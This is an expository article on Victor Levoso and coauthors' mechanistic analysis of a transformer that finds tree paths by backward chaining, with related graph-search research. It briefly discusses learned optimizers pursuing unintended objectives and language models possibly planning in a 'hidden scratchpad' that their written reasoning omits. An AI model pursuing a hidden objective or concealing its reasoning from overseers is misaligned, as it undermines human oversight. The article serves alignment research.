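# Victor Levoso's interpretability research on search and backward chaining in transformers

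## Levoso's question: do neural networks learn to search?

Victor Levoso Fernández is an independent researcher who studies whether small neural networks learn to search, plan and optimize internally. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which uses a trained network's weights and internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to reverse-engineer its algorithm. The best-known result appears in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri et al., 2024), where Levoso is one of three equal lead authors. The paper explains how a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, finds paths through trees by working back from the goal.

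In a profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, Levoso mentions a master's degree in computer science and a wish to start a career in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The thesis was on decision transformers, which predict an agent's next action from its past observations and actions and a target for future reward. Levoso then took the online interpretability training of SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, and later joined the stream that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda led there. After that, Levoso worked independently on toy models, according to a later project proposal by Levoso, *Out-of-context learning interpretability*. A toy model is a small network trained on one simple artificial task so that researchers can study how it works in detail. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $86,000 from the funder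 Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants, for "Levoso Algorithm Interpretability".

### Searching, and searching for the wrong thing

Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs score well on some measure. A network might reach a good score by storing many learned responses, or by running its own optimization process on every input. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named the second case mesa-optimization. They count a system as an optimizer only if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on some objective, and represents that objective explicitly.

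The definition concerns the algorithm, not the behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but doesn't search for ways to do it, because its designer already did. Similarly, a network that always gives good answers may or may not be an optimizer, and finding out will often require looking inside it.

Hubinger and colleagues separate two safety problems. The first is unintended optimization. Training might produce a network that searches even though nobody asked for that, and a powerful search can arrive at extreme actions that its designers never considered. The second is inner alignment, which concerns the search's objective. Programmers specify the objective for training (the base objective), but not the objective inside the resulting network (the mesa-objective). Training only favours a mesa-objective that does well on the training examples. For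 example, if an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

A network can therefore search without having a bad objective. Levoso's experiments address whether networks search at all. The tree-search network receives its goal in the prompt, so evidence of search inside it is not evidence of a hidden objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

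### Why training might produce search, and why it might not

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth on LessWrong, 2022) gave an influential account of the kind of search to look for. A general-purpose search process takes in a goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that achieves it. Its key property is that it can be retargeted by giving it a different goal. This idea partly motivated the tree-search work, in which Levoso and his coauthors studied the simpler and much better understood problem of finding a path through a graph.

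Wentworth argues that efficient search usually breaks a problem into smaller ones and uses heuristics, rather than generating whole plans and throwing out the bad ones, as many people imagine. A route planner going from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, solves smaller problems such as getting to Sacramento, and can use the same procedure for each. One general way to produce heuristics is to drop some of the problem's constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a rough guide to which corridor to try first.

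The argument that training would find such a process relies on compactness. A solution that needs fewer parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so it takes up more of the space that training explores and training is more likely to find it. When the problems are varied, this favours one reusable search procedure over many special-purpose ones. Ivan Vendrov, replying under the post, doubted the compactness step. Vendrov argued that if most parameters were free to vary, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth of its size or less, but in practice performance dropped badly after a factor of about two. Vendrov also noted that the benefit of reusing one procedure is strongest in recurrent networks, which can run the same component repeatedly, something transformers cannot do within a single pass. Even so, Vendrov came away thinking learned search was more likely than before.

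*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from the winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, makes a fuller case against clean search. It compares a transformer to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation and runs no real tree search. The post argues that a feed-forward network is unlikely to contain a neat algorithm, because it would need a separate copy of the same step in layer after layer, which wastes limited space. Its testable predictions were that neither networks that learn small optimization problems nor networks that solve mazes would rediscover the textbook algorithm. One commenter disagreed about the space argument and thought that a network with enough layers for the size of the problem would learn that algorithm.

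An experiment on a small network can at least partly resolve this disagreement, and Levoso gives a similar reason for doing such experiments.

### The case for toy models

In the project proposal *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability*, Levoso (2023) wrote that many disputes in alignment come down to intuitions about agency and optimization in machine learning systems, and that "we are deeply confused about this topic". Levoso suggested that studying toy models might bring insight, or at least clearer evidence for one view or another. The immediate example was a DeepMind paper reporting that a transformer had learned to do reinforcement learning within its context. Sam Marks, in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, suspected that the model had learned a much simpler trick. Both sides were explaining the same behaviour, and Levoso proposed to examine the internals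 of such a model.

Small models are attractive mostly for practical reasons. When a model has only a few layers and the correct answer to its task is known at every step, a researcher can inspect each component and has a fair chance of explaining all of them. Levoso expected to learn something even if the model solved the task "without doing anything interesting." If he didn't, the work would still build techniques and skills for studying larger models.

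Whether the findings carry over to larger models is much less certain. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests that studying toy networks that play chess to learn about AI takeover plans could be about as fruitful as studying how babies plan hand movements to understand adults who plan to take over the world. However, one co-author said in a reply to comments that they were looking for small models that do fairly general optimization, and that finding them would change their mind. Levoso later became more doubtful too, and thought it likely that work on planning and mesa-optimization would turn up only "boring" results that do not generalize. A sensible middle position is that a toy model can disprove a claim that transformers never learn a certain kind of algorithm, but cannot show how often large language models learn one.

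Levoso's broader reason for working on interpretability is that aligning AI seems unlikely to succeed unless researchers understand the systems they are building. The same understanding could help people build more capable systems, but Levoso judges the field "mostly net positive". The proposal allows for withholding some results, for instance if the team found a better reinforcement learning algorithm inside a model than any then in use.

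### How a transformer moves information

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens. In ordinary text these are words or pieces of words, and in a toy task they can be single symbols, such as the label of one node in a tree. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to that vector. Brinkmann and colleagues write the update at position *i* in layer *ℓ* as:

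$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here *x* is the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, *a* is the output of the layer's attention heads, and *m* is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Since layers add to the stream, what one layer writes can remain there for a later layer to read. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability.

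Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head compares the information there with the information at the other available positions, turns the matches into weights, and copies in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. When nearly all the weight falls on one position, the head works as a lookup that finds the matching entry and copies what is stored there.

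The networks in this line of work use causal masking, so an attention head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. If the prompt lists node A and then node B, the network can combine information about both at B's position but not at A's. Where a network can assemble a fact therefore depends on the order in which the prompt presents the pieces.

The number of layers sets a further limit. Suppose a network must find a node's great-grandparent from a shuffled list of parent-child pairs. It must look up the parent first, then the grandparent, then the great-grandparent. A head can read only what earlier layers have written, so a network that climbs one link at a time needs three layers for these three lookups. With *L* layers, it can do at most *L* lookups in a row during one forward pass, the single run from input to prediction. Brinkmann and colleagues found that their six-layer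 network uses its first layer for preparation, which leaves *L* − 1, or five, lookups.

The cap applies to chains of dependent steps. Each layer processes all positions at once, so a transformer can still do many computations in parallel. Language models can get past the cap by writing out intermediate steps, since each new token starts another forward pass with that token in the input. The tree-search task rules this out because the network must output the next node of the path immediately, and at a fork it cannot determine the right node without working out where the goal lies.

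### Three ways to test an explanation

Levoso describes a hands-on approach of taking the simplest example of the task, studying its attention patterns closely, forming a hypothesis about how the network solves it, and then checking whether the hypothesis holds on other examples and under interventions. The tree-search paper uses three standard methods for this check.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a given fact from a model's activations. Brinkmann and colleagues use logistic regression on the residual stream at a chosen position and layer, for example to predict which edge of the tree that position holds. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the information is probably there, but it could be a by-product that no later layer uses. If the probe fails, the network might still store the fact in a form that a linear classifier cannot pick out. When a probe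 fails on the activations before a layer and succeeds on those after it, that layer very likely put the information there.

Activation patching tests for cause and effect. The researcher takes a clean input with correct answer *r* and a corrupted input with a different correct answer *r′*, and saves the activations of one component on the clean input. The network then runs on the corrupted input with those saved activations in place of its own. The measure is the difference between the two answers' logits:

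$$LD(r, r') = \text{Logit}(r) - \text{Logit}(r')$$

Without the patch, a competent network favours *r′* on the corrupted input, so the difference is negative. If the patch raises the difference, the component carries information that the prediction depends on. That information could be the goal, the next node, or some feature correlated with them. A patch that has no effect is not conclusive either, because another component may do the same job.

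Causal scrubbing starts from a definite claim about what an activation represents. Say the claim is that a certain head writes the goal's grandparent into the final position and contributes nothing else of importance. Its output on one tree should then be interchangeable with its output on any other tree where the goal has the same grandparent, however much the rest of the tree differs. The researcher makes the swap and measures how much of the network's performance survives:

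$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{scrubbed} - L_{random}}{L_{model} - L_{random}}$$

Each *L* on the right is a loss, a measure of prediction error. $L_{model}$ is the loss of the intact network, $L_{scrubbed}$ is its loss after the swap, and $L_{random}$ is the loss of a model that gives every token the same logit. With made-up losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 3.1, in that order, the score is 0.9, so the network keeps 90% of its advantage over uniform guessing. A score of 1 means the swap did no harm. The score is negative if the swapped network does worse than uniform guessing, which can happen when it assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

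Brinkmann and colleagues regard this as stronger evidence than patching, and they take a mostly recovered loss to demonstrate that the activation corresponds to a specific variable in a higher-level description of the algorithm. That seems fair when the swapped inputs share only that variable. If they also share another feature, the researcher cannot tell from a high score which of the two mattered. The score is also an average over the inputs the researcher chose, so an explanation can do well on short paths and still be wrong about long ones.

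## How the transformer works backward from the goal

The tree-search paper began as an attempt to understand how transformers find paths through any directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links. Levoso and the coauthors trained networks with four attention heads per layer that could find these paths, but so many interacting components were hard to interpret by hand. They eventually restricted the project to trees and studied a network with one head per layer.

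Levoso shares lead authorship with Jannik Brinkmann of the University of Mannheim and Abhay Sheshadri of Georgia Tech. The other two authors are Paul Swoboda of Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf and Christian Bartelt of Mannheim. The five released a preprint in February 2024 and gave a talk titled *Backward Chaining Circuits in a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Reasoning Task* at a workshop of ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. They published the final version that August in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

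### The task

Each training example is a random binary tree, in which no node has more than two children. The tree has 16 nodes and 15 edges, each running from a parent to a child. One leaf, a node without children, is the goal. The prompt lists the edges in shuffled order, followed by the goal and the root, and the network must output the nodes on the path from the root to the goal.

In one of the paper's examples, the root is node 10, its children are 3 and 14, and the goal is 9. The correct output is 3, 1, 15, 9. The first node is the hardest to get right. Both 3 and 14 have two children, and the edges next to the root don't show which of them leads to 9, so the network has to work out the whole route before it outputs anything. After it outputs 3, it has to choose between 7 and 1, and the rest of the path has no forks.

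Working forward from the root means following several branches, most of which don't reach the goal. Working backward is much simpler because every node except the root has exactly one parent. The parent of the goal, 9, is 15, the parent of 15 is 1, the parent of 1 is 3, and the parent of 3 is the root, 10. The right first step from the root is therefore 3. AI researchers have long called this method backward chaining. The training data do not favour it over other methods, because a tree has only one path from root to goal and any method that finds it gives the same answer.

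The prompt's format also matters for the circuit. Each node has one token for when it is the parent in an edge, such as 15, and another for when it is the child, such as →15. These tokens, plus a comma, a vertical bar and a colon, make up the 35-token vocabulary. Every prompt has the same layout, with the goal at position 45 (counting from zero), so a head can find the goal by position alone.

### The trained network

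The network has six layers with one attention head each, a residual stream 128 numbers wide, and 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 trees, which took less than a day on a single graphics card, and tested it on 15,000 trees it had not seen. It got every node in the path right for 99.7% of the test trees, failing on roughly 45.

Memorisation cannot explain this result. The paper's formula for the number of labelled binary trees with *n* + 1 nodes is

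$$(n+1)! \cdot C(n), \qquad C(n) = \frac{(2n)!}{(n+1)!\,n!}$$

There are about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees with 16 nodes, so the training set contained far fewer than one in a trillion of them. The network could in principle still achieve high accuracy on new trees by using a collection of shortcuts that usually work, so the researchers had to examine its internal computations to determine which general method it uses.

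### From the goal to the root, one layer at a time

The first layer prepares information that the later layers need. For each edge, the layer's attention head copies the parent into the child's position, which comes directly after the parent's. The child's position then holds both ends of the edge. Brinkmann and colleagues call this edge token concatenation. Causal masking allows copying only in this direction.

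At each step, the same head also copies the goal into the final position, where the network makes its next prediction. That position holds the root at the start, and afterward the latest node the network has output.

From the second layer on, each head takes the node that the previous layer wrote into the final position, finds the edge where that node is the child, and copies the parent. Brinkmann and colleagues named these heads "deduction heads."

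For example, a small tree might contain the path 3→7→2→9, with 3 as the root and 9 as the goal. Node 3 also branches to 8, and node 7 also branches to 5. The network's first step must be to either 7 or 8.

| Layer | Where the head finds the information | What it copies to the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal's position | 9 |
| 2 | The child position of edge 2→9 | 2 |
| 3 | The child position of edge 7→2 | 7 |
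| 4 | The child position of edge 3→7 | 3 |

After the fourth layer, the climb has reached the path's current node. The final position now holds the whole route in reverse, and the correct next node is 7. The route leaves out the side branches to 8 and 5 because no step of the climb searches for them. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the climb in more detail than the last step, in which the network picks 7 out of the nodes it has gathered.

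The network outputs 7, and another forward pass begins with 7 in the final position. The first layer again brings in the goal, 9, the next two layers climb to 2 and then 7, and the network outputs 2. On the third pass, the network needs only one climb, from 9 to 2, to determine that the next node is 9.

### Deduction heads and induction heads

Deduction heads resemble induction heads, which other researchers had already found in language models. An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" occurs once and "Harry" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Potter". A deduction head works the other way round and retrieves what came before:

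$$\text{induction: } [A][B] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B] \qquad\qquad \text{deduction: } [A][B] \ldots [B] \rightarrow [A]$$

Given "Potter", it would retrieve "Harry". In the tree task, *A* is the parent and *B* is the child, so retrieving the earlier item means moving up one edge.

Both kinds of head depend on an earlier head that copies each token one place forward, but they usually use the copy differently. An induction head searches for a position whose copied token matches the current one, and then retrieves the token that originally stood there. A deduction head searches by the original token and retrieves the copy. (In an appendix, Brinkmann and colleagues instead attribute the deduction head's matching to the earlier copy, an arrangement known as K-composition. That is hard to square with the description in their main text.)

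To climb more than one edge, the transformer needs a stack of similar deduction heads, one per layer, whereas a computer program would reuse a single component in a loop. Training produced the kind of repetition that the sceptics in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* thought would waste too much space.

### Evidence for the circuit

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the first layer with linear probes. They trained each probe on 8,000 examples and tested it on 8,000 new ones, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect. A probe for the full edge at the child's position scored 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the parent's position, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, as expected given the causal mask. The score of a probe for the goal at the positions along the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

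These jumps leave little doubt about where the information arrives. To see how it gets there, the researchers examined the weights that determine which positions attend to which. In the first layer, each child's position attends most strongly to the position directly before it, and all positions after the goal attend to the goal. In the second layer, the goal that the first head copied matches the child token with the same label, as a deduction head requires. The researchers could not analyze later layers this way because the feed-forward networks between the heads make the calculation intractable.

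The evidence for the later layers therefore comes mainly from causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. Here the hypothesis is that the head in layer *ℓ* writes to the final position the node *ℓ* − 1 edges above the goal. Layer 1 would write the goal itself, layer 2 its parent, and layer 3 its grandparent.

To test a head, the researchers took two trees that share the node at that distance above the goal. For layer 3 in the example above, the shared node is 7, two edges above the goal, so a tree with the path 11→7→4→12 and the goal 12 would be a suitable partner. If the head writes only "7", swapping in its output from the other tree should make no difference. If it also writes the goal or the route below 7, the swap gives the network information about the wrong tree, and its loss should rise.

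For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. On these paths, the trees in each pair have little in common apart from the matched node, so it is hard to see what else the heads could be passing on. The result is also convincing because the same test could fail, as it did on longer paths. There, the heads in the first four layers still behaved as predicted, but swapping the outputs of the heads in layers 5 and 6 made the network predict wrong nodes with high confidence. Those two heads do other work when the goal is far away.

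Brinkmann and colleagues also checked how the climb progresses from layer to layer. They removed the last few layers and trained a linear map to predict the next node from the remaining activations. They repeated this after each layer to find the best prediction available at that stage, and drew these predictions onto the tree for four examples. The drawings illustrate the mechanism, but four examples add little to the causal evidence.

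All of this analysis used prompts that list the edges in backward order, from the leaves up to the root, even though training used shuffled lists. This probably matters little for the main circuit, because the final position comes after every edge and can attend to all of them, and each parent comes directly before its child regardless of edge order. Order matters more for the network's extra computation at earlier positions on long paths, where Brinkmann and colleagues report preliminary signs of small differences.

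### How far the climb can reach

Some informal descriptions of the result give the limit on the climb as *L* edges instead of *L* − 1. The difference depends on where the climb has to end.

Suppose the goal is six edges below the current node. The first layer supplies the goal, and the next five each climb one edge, reaching a child of the current node, which is the right answer. In principle, then, six layers could be enough for six edges. However, the network would need some way to detect that it has reached a child of the current node without climbing to the current node itself. If the climb has to reach the current node, the limit is five edges. The experiments support this lower limit, since on paths of more than five edges the network depends heavily on partial paths that it stores at other positions.

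The simple climb has to cover only the distance between the goal and the current node, not the whole path from the root. That distance shrinks by one edge with each node the network outputs. On a path of eight edges, the climb falls short only for the first three predictions, because five edges or fewer remain from the fourth prediction on.

This circuit covers one edge per layer, but other transformers can cover more. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, constructed a transformer with *k* layers that can check whether a goal lies within 1 + 2^(*k*−3) edges, for *k* of at least 3. With six layers, that is nine edges. After the first few layers, each additional layer roughly doubles the distance by combining information about which nodes are reachable from which. But Ma and Sojoudi chose the weights by hand and let every position attend to every other, so ordinary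 training may not find this construction.

Trained networks can also handle far fewer steps than their layers allow. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained small transformers with eight layers and one head per layer on star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central node. The network had to name the first node on the branch that leads to the target. It learned to do this when the target was three edges away but not when it was four, and adding layers or heads did not help. Fine-tuned versions of the much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few examples in its prompt.

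The difference probably comes from the mix of training examples. Xu and colleagues trained each network on goals at a single distance, so it received no reward for getting part of the way. Random trees contain goals at many distances, so a network can first learn to climb one edge and then extend the same method. Xu and colleagues explain earlier successes on deeper problems this way.

When their small transformer succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the edges between the target and the centre, which suggests that it also worked backward. Attention patterns are weaker evidence than the swaps in the tree-search paper, but they come from a different network, which a different team trained on a different kind of graph.

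### A proof for networks that write out their steps

The backward-chaining circuit also led to theoretical work. In the NeurIPS paper *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to solve the same path-finding problem if it writes out its intermediate steps, a practice known as chain of thought.

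The easier of their two tasks is to output the path from the goal back to the root. A single attention head is enough. At each step it gives every edge *j* in the prompt a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(y_j^{\top} B\, x\right)$$

where *x* is the vector for the current node, *y_j* is the vector for the child in edge *j*, and *B* is the matrix that training adjusts. In the ideal solution, the exponent is a large number *α* when the child is the current node and zero otherwise. Nearly all the weight then falls on the one edge that leads into the current node, and the head copies that edge, including the parent. With 17 positions to choose from, the right one gets about 90% of the weight when *α* is 5 and more than 99.9% when *α* is 10. This is the same lookup that a deduction head performs.

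The harder task is to output the path from the root to the goal, as in the tree-search paper. The network first writes the path from the goal back to the root and then reverses it, which takes two heads. One finds the next edge, and the other tracks the direction and switches it when the path reaches the root.

Yang and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist and that gradient descent finds them when the trainable matrices start at zero. The number of steps needed to bring the training error below *ε* grows roughly as 1/*ε* for the backward task and as 1/*ε*^(3/2) for the forward task, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the tree. The trained network also works on trees of other shapes, provided their labels come from the same set. The proofs use perfect binary trees for training and assume that the vectors for different nodes are perpendicular. In experiments, the error also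 fell to zero on 1,024 random trees whose nodes had up to three children.

The main difference is that the network Levoso and the coauthors studied must complete its climb within one forward pass, whereas the one-layer network outputs each node it finds. The one-layer network can therefore use the same head for every edge, and the length of the path no longer depends on the number of layers.

The theory also makes the learning problem easier in two ways. Each edge enters the network as one unit containing both parent and child, so the network doesn't need a first layer to join them. More importantly, the training examples include the backward path, whereas the six-layer network saw only correct paths from root to goal and still learned to work backward. The theorem therefore confirms that gradient descent can learn the basic lookup, but it does not explain why the six-layer network learned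 to work backward internally without examples.

Both results also depend on trees having at most one path between any two nodes, which is why Ma and Sojoudi call trees "search-trivial". In a general directed graph, several edges can lead into the same node, so working backward also involves choices and dead ends. A network can start from the goal only if it knows where the goal is and has the full list of edges. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by the team behind the one-layer proof, studies a network without this information. The network sees only the nodes it visits and earns a reward only for reaching the goal. It provably learns to explore forward from the root, remember which branches it has tried, and turn back when one fails.

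## What the transformer does when the path is too long

A tree with 16 nodes can contain a path of up to 15 edges, but the climb at the final position covers only five. The network still does well on longer paths because it also climbs from several other nodes at the same time and joins the results. When that isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that helps it avoid dead ends.

### Storing partial paths at register tokens

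The additional climbs take place at positions that Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. The network can use these positions as working memory because they hold nothing it still uses. The commas and the vertical bar carry no information about the tree, and the parent positions become redundant once the first layer has copied each parent into its child's position.

A register starts climbing the same way the final position does, by copying in a node in the first layer. The final position copies in the goal, while a register copies in some other node, which becomes its subgoal. The deduction heads in later layers act on all positions at once, so climbing from a subgoal takes no extra layers. In one of the paper's examples, positions 39 and 44 each climb from a different subgoal while the final position climbs from the goal.

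To find out how the network selects subgoals, Brinkmann and colleagues recorded the choices in 1,000 trees. They found that a register usually attends to the same label. Position 36, for instance, attends to node 6 most of the time. It picks something else if node 6 has not yet appeared in the prompt, or if node 6 is a leaf and therefore never appears as a parent. The first layer's weights explain much of this. The relevant matrix is

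$$R_P = W_P\, W_{QK}\, W_E^{\top}$$

where $W_P$ holds the vectors for positions, $W_E$ holds the vectors for tokens, and $W_{QK}$ determines how strongly the head matches one with the other. A large entry means that a position attends strongly to a token, whatever the tree looks like. Each register position has large entries for particular parent tokens.

The choice of subgoal cannot depend on the goal, because the registers come earlier in the prompt and the causal mask prevents them from attending to it. Node 6 can also be almost anywhere in a new tree, so a fixed preference for that label makes the starting point arbitrary. Many of the partial paths will be useless for the question that follows, but the network computes them anyway because those positions would otherwise be idle.

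### Joining the partial paths

Suppose the final position has climbed from the goal G through C to B, so it holds B→C→G, and a register that started at B has climbed through E to A, so it holds A→E→B. In path merging, the network copies the register's piece into the final position, joining the two pieces at B. The final position then holds A→E→B→C→G, having climbed two edges in one step.

The six-layer network could climb those four edges without help, but the same operation is useful on longer paths. By the end of layer 4, each position can have climbed three edges, so one merge could add up to three more. Even two perfect merges at the final position, in layers 5 and 6, would reach only nine edges above the goal.

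A register's subgoal can be useful even if it isn't on the route. All upward climbs in a tree lead towards the root, so a climb that starts on a side branch eventually joins the route, and the edges above that junction are useful. The climb only has to reach the junction before the layers run out.

Brinkmann and colleagues used a linear probe to check whether the registers contain partial paths. The heads put nearly all their attention on one position at a time, so the researchers could read off which nodes each register should have collected. They then trained the probe to recover that partial path from the register's activations after layer 4, and it achieved an F1 score of 92.82%. This is good evidence that the registers store what the heads look up, but a probe cannot show that the network uses the stored information.

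To address that gap, the researchers ran a patching experiment on trees with long paths and forks. They replaced the register activations after layer 4 with activations from another such tree, and measured the change in the logit difference between the two trees' answers over 10 runs of 1,000 samples each. The swap had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The network therefore relies on the registers at exactly the distances that are too long for the simple climb.

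These results are strong evidence that the stored paths matter, but weaker evidence for exactly how the network merges them, because swapping the registers' contents would also disrupt a network that combined the same information differently. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, retrained a network on the task and concluded that researchers do not yet fully understand the merging mechanism. Patching also did not explain all of the network's behaviour on long paths, and Brinkmann and colleagues attribute some of the rest to the rule of thumb.

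### Looking one step ahead

The rule of thumb, which the paper calls one-step lookahead, favours children of the current node that have children of their own. The heads in layers 5 and 6 carry it out. They attend to the child position of every edge in the tree except the edges that leave the current node. Their output then changes the logits in three ways:

- Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its child.
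- Each edge they attend to raises the logit of its parent.
- Each node already in the path lowers its own logit.

Suppose every change has a size of 1, the current node is 10, and the edges are 10→3, 10→14, 3→5 and 5→9. The heads skip the first two edges because both start at node 10.

| Node | Change as a child | Change as a parent | Change for being in the path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (child of 10, not a leaf) | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
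| 14 (child of 10, leaf) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (further down) | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 (further down, leaf) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 (current node) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Node 3 scores highest because having children raises its score and it does not receive the usual penalty for being a child. Node 14 does not receive the penalty either, but it has no children to raise its score.

The rule gives no good basis for choosing between the current node's children when both have children of their own. In this simplified version, a node elsewhere in the tree with two children would also score +1 and tie with node 3. But the rule works best on long paths, where the network needs it. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes and leaves only two for side branches, so a wrong turn nearly always leads straight to a leaf.

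Linear probes at the final position support this account. Probes identifying the current node's children had an F1 score of 0.00 after layer 4, 47.88 after layer 5 and 98.20 after layer 6. Probes identifying which of those children are leaves scored 49.71 after layer 5 and 95.76 after layer 6. This information therefore appears in layers 5 and 6, whose heads stop behaving like deduction heads on long paths.

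Brinkmann and colleagues also repeated their causal scrubbing test, but left alone whatever these two heads copied from the child positions and the registers, and swapped the rest. The network kept most of its performance at all path lengths, which shows that the information these heads need comes from those positions. The test does not confirm the three logit effects or the merging procedure, because it leaves intact anything else the heads might do with the same information.

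### How far the explanation reaches

Most of the analysis concerns a single trained network. abhayesian's *Finding Backward Chaining Circuits in Transformers Trained on Tree Search* (2024), a LessWrong summary of the paper, mentions several other networks of the same size. Their attention patterns suggested something like register tokens, but not in exactly the same form. Other researchers have found that networks trained on modular addition can learn quite different algorithms, so some variation is to be expected here too.

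Maltoni and Ferrara ran a more thorough check, starting from the released code and fixing how it measured accuracy, generated trees and represented nodes. The code measured accuracy by individual tokens, although the original paper describes its 99.7% as the share of complete paths predicted correctly. The original network may therefore have failed on more test trees than that figure implies. The replication reached 99.9% on complete paths, so a network of this size can learn the task.

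The code also introduced a bias into the training trees. It built the path to the goal first and then attached the remaining nodes in order of their labels, so if a parent was not on the path, its child always had a higher label. An edge from 12 to 5, for example, would show that 12 was on the path. A network could use this clue without tracing any connections.

Maltoni and Ferrara removed the bias. They also dropped the separate tokens for parents and children, which they found unnecessary, and report that the original findings held. They mostly describe the basic climb, so their support for path merging is less direct. The bias mattered much more in a variant where the network only had to output whether the goal was reachable. Accuracy was 80–90% with the bias and about 50–60% without it.

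The replication also supports the idea that a network learns short climbs first and then extends them. Early in training, the replication's model was much more accurate on nodes close to the goal and on short paths.

Another limitation is that the analysis covers only edge lists that run from the leaves up to the root. According to the LessWrong summary, the network behaves differently when the list starts at the root. Each child then comes after all the edges above it, so the causal mask doesn't stop its position from climbing towards the root, and the network uses all 15 child positions as registers. The basic strategy is the same, but the role of each position depends on the prompt, and a shuffled list could produce a mixture of the two patterns.

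Having one attention head per layer probably also made the circuit easier to read, because a layer then has less room to spread a job across components. It remains open whether the four-head networks that Levoso and the coauthors had found too hard to interpret used registers in a similar way.

A reader's comment under the summary noted that this network has only one task, so it can devote almost every layer to climbing, whereas a language model needs its layers for many other things. The commenter asked whether competition from other tasks would make the network fail on the longest paths first or make the whole climb less reliable. A network with several tasks might also use its first layers to identify the task, leaving fewer for the climb, or it might start climbing immediately and suppress the result if it turned out to be irrelevant. The commenter proposed training on a mixture of path-finding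 and ordinary text in similar notation. If such a network started climbing immediately, it might be worth looking for similar computations in the early layers of large models.

### Do language models have a hidden scratchpad?

Language models often write out their reasoning, possibly because they cannot plan much in a single forward pass. According to the LessWrong summary, they might get around this limit with a "hidden scratchpad". Like the tree network, they would prepare several partial plans at different tokens and combine them in the final layers. Their written reasoning would then leave out some of the planning.

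Brinkmann and colleagues had some reason to take this idea seriously, because earlier work had found that image models store general information in patches with little content, and that adding uninformative tokens to a prompt can improve a language model's results. Researchers have since found fairly good evidence that some language models store plans at such tokens, but much weaker evidence that the models merge partial plans.

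The closest match to path merging appears in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), where Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to name the next node on a path through a directed graph without cycles. The networks they analysed had six layers with one head each, but no causal mask. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If node 1 can reach node 3 and node 3 can reach node 5, the network adds node 5 to the set for node 1. The sets can double in size with every layer, so the reach of the search can grow exponentially.

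This is a similar strategy using a different circuit. Both networks work on many partial paths in parallel, but the tree network climbs one edge at a time and merges paths only at the end. The networks that Saparov and colleagues studied merge paths at every layer and have no separate main climb. This may be partly because they have no causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole graph.

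Saparov and colleagues also found that when they kept the network at eight layers and made the graphs larger, the share of successful training runs fell towards zero. Larger networks did not solve the problem on graphs of 31 nodes. Letting the networks write out their search steps reduced the number of layers they needed, but they still performed poorly on larger graphs. They concluded that scaling up transformers would not produce robust search. That forecast is too broad to rest on experiments with small networks trained only on graph problems. The experiments do show that a network can have enough layers for a search algorithm and still fail to learn it.

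There is also evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead. A simple probe on its activations can predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, and one attention head carries information back from the square of a future move. The strategy is similar in that later moves influence the current one, but these findings do not show that the chess network uses the tree network's chain of lookups or its merging step.

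The best-known evidence in language models comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They approximated parts of the model with simpler units, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and tested their explanations on the model itself. In one couplet, the first line ends in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

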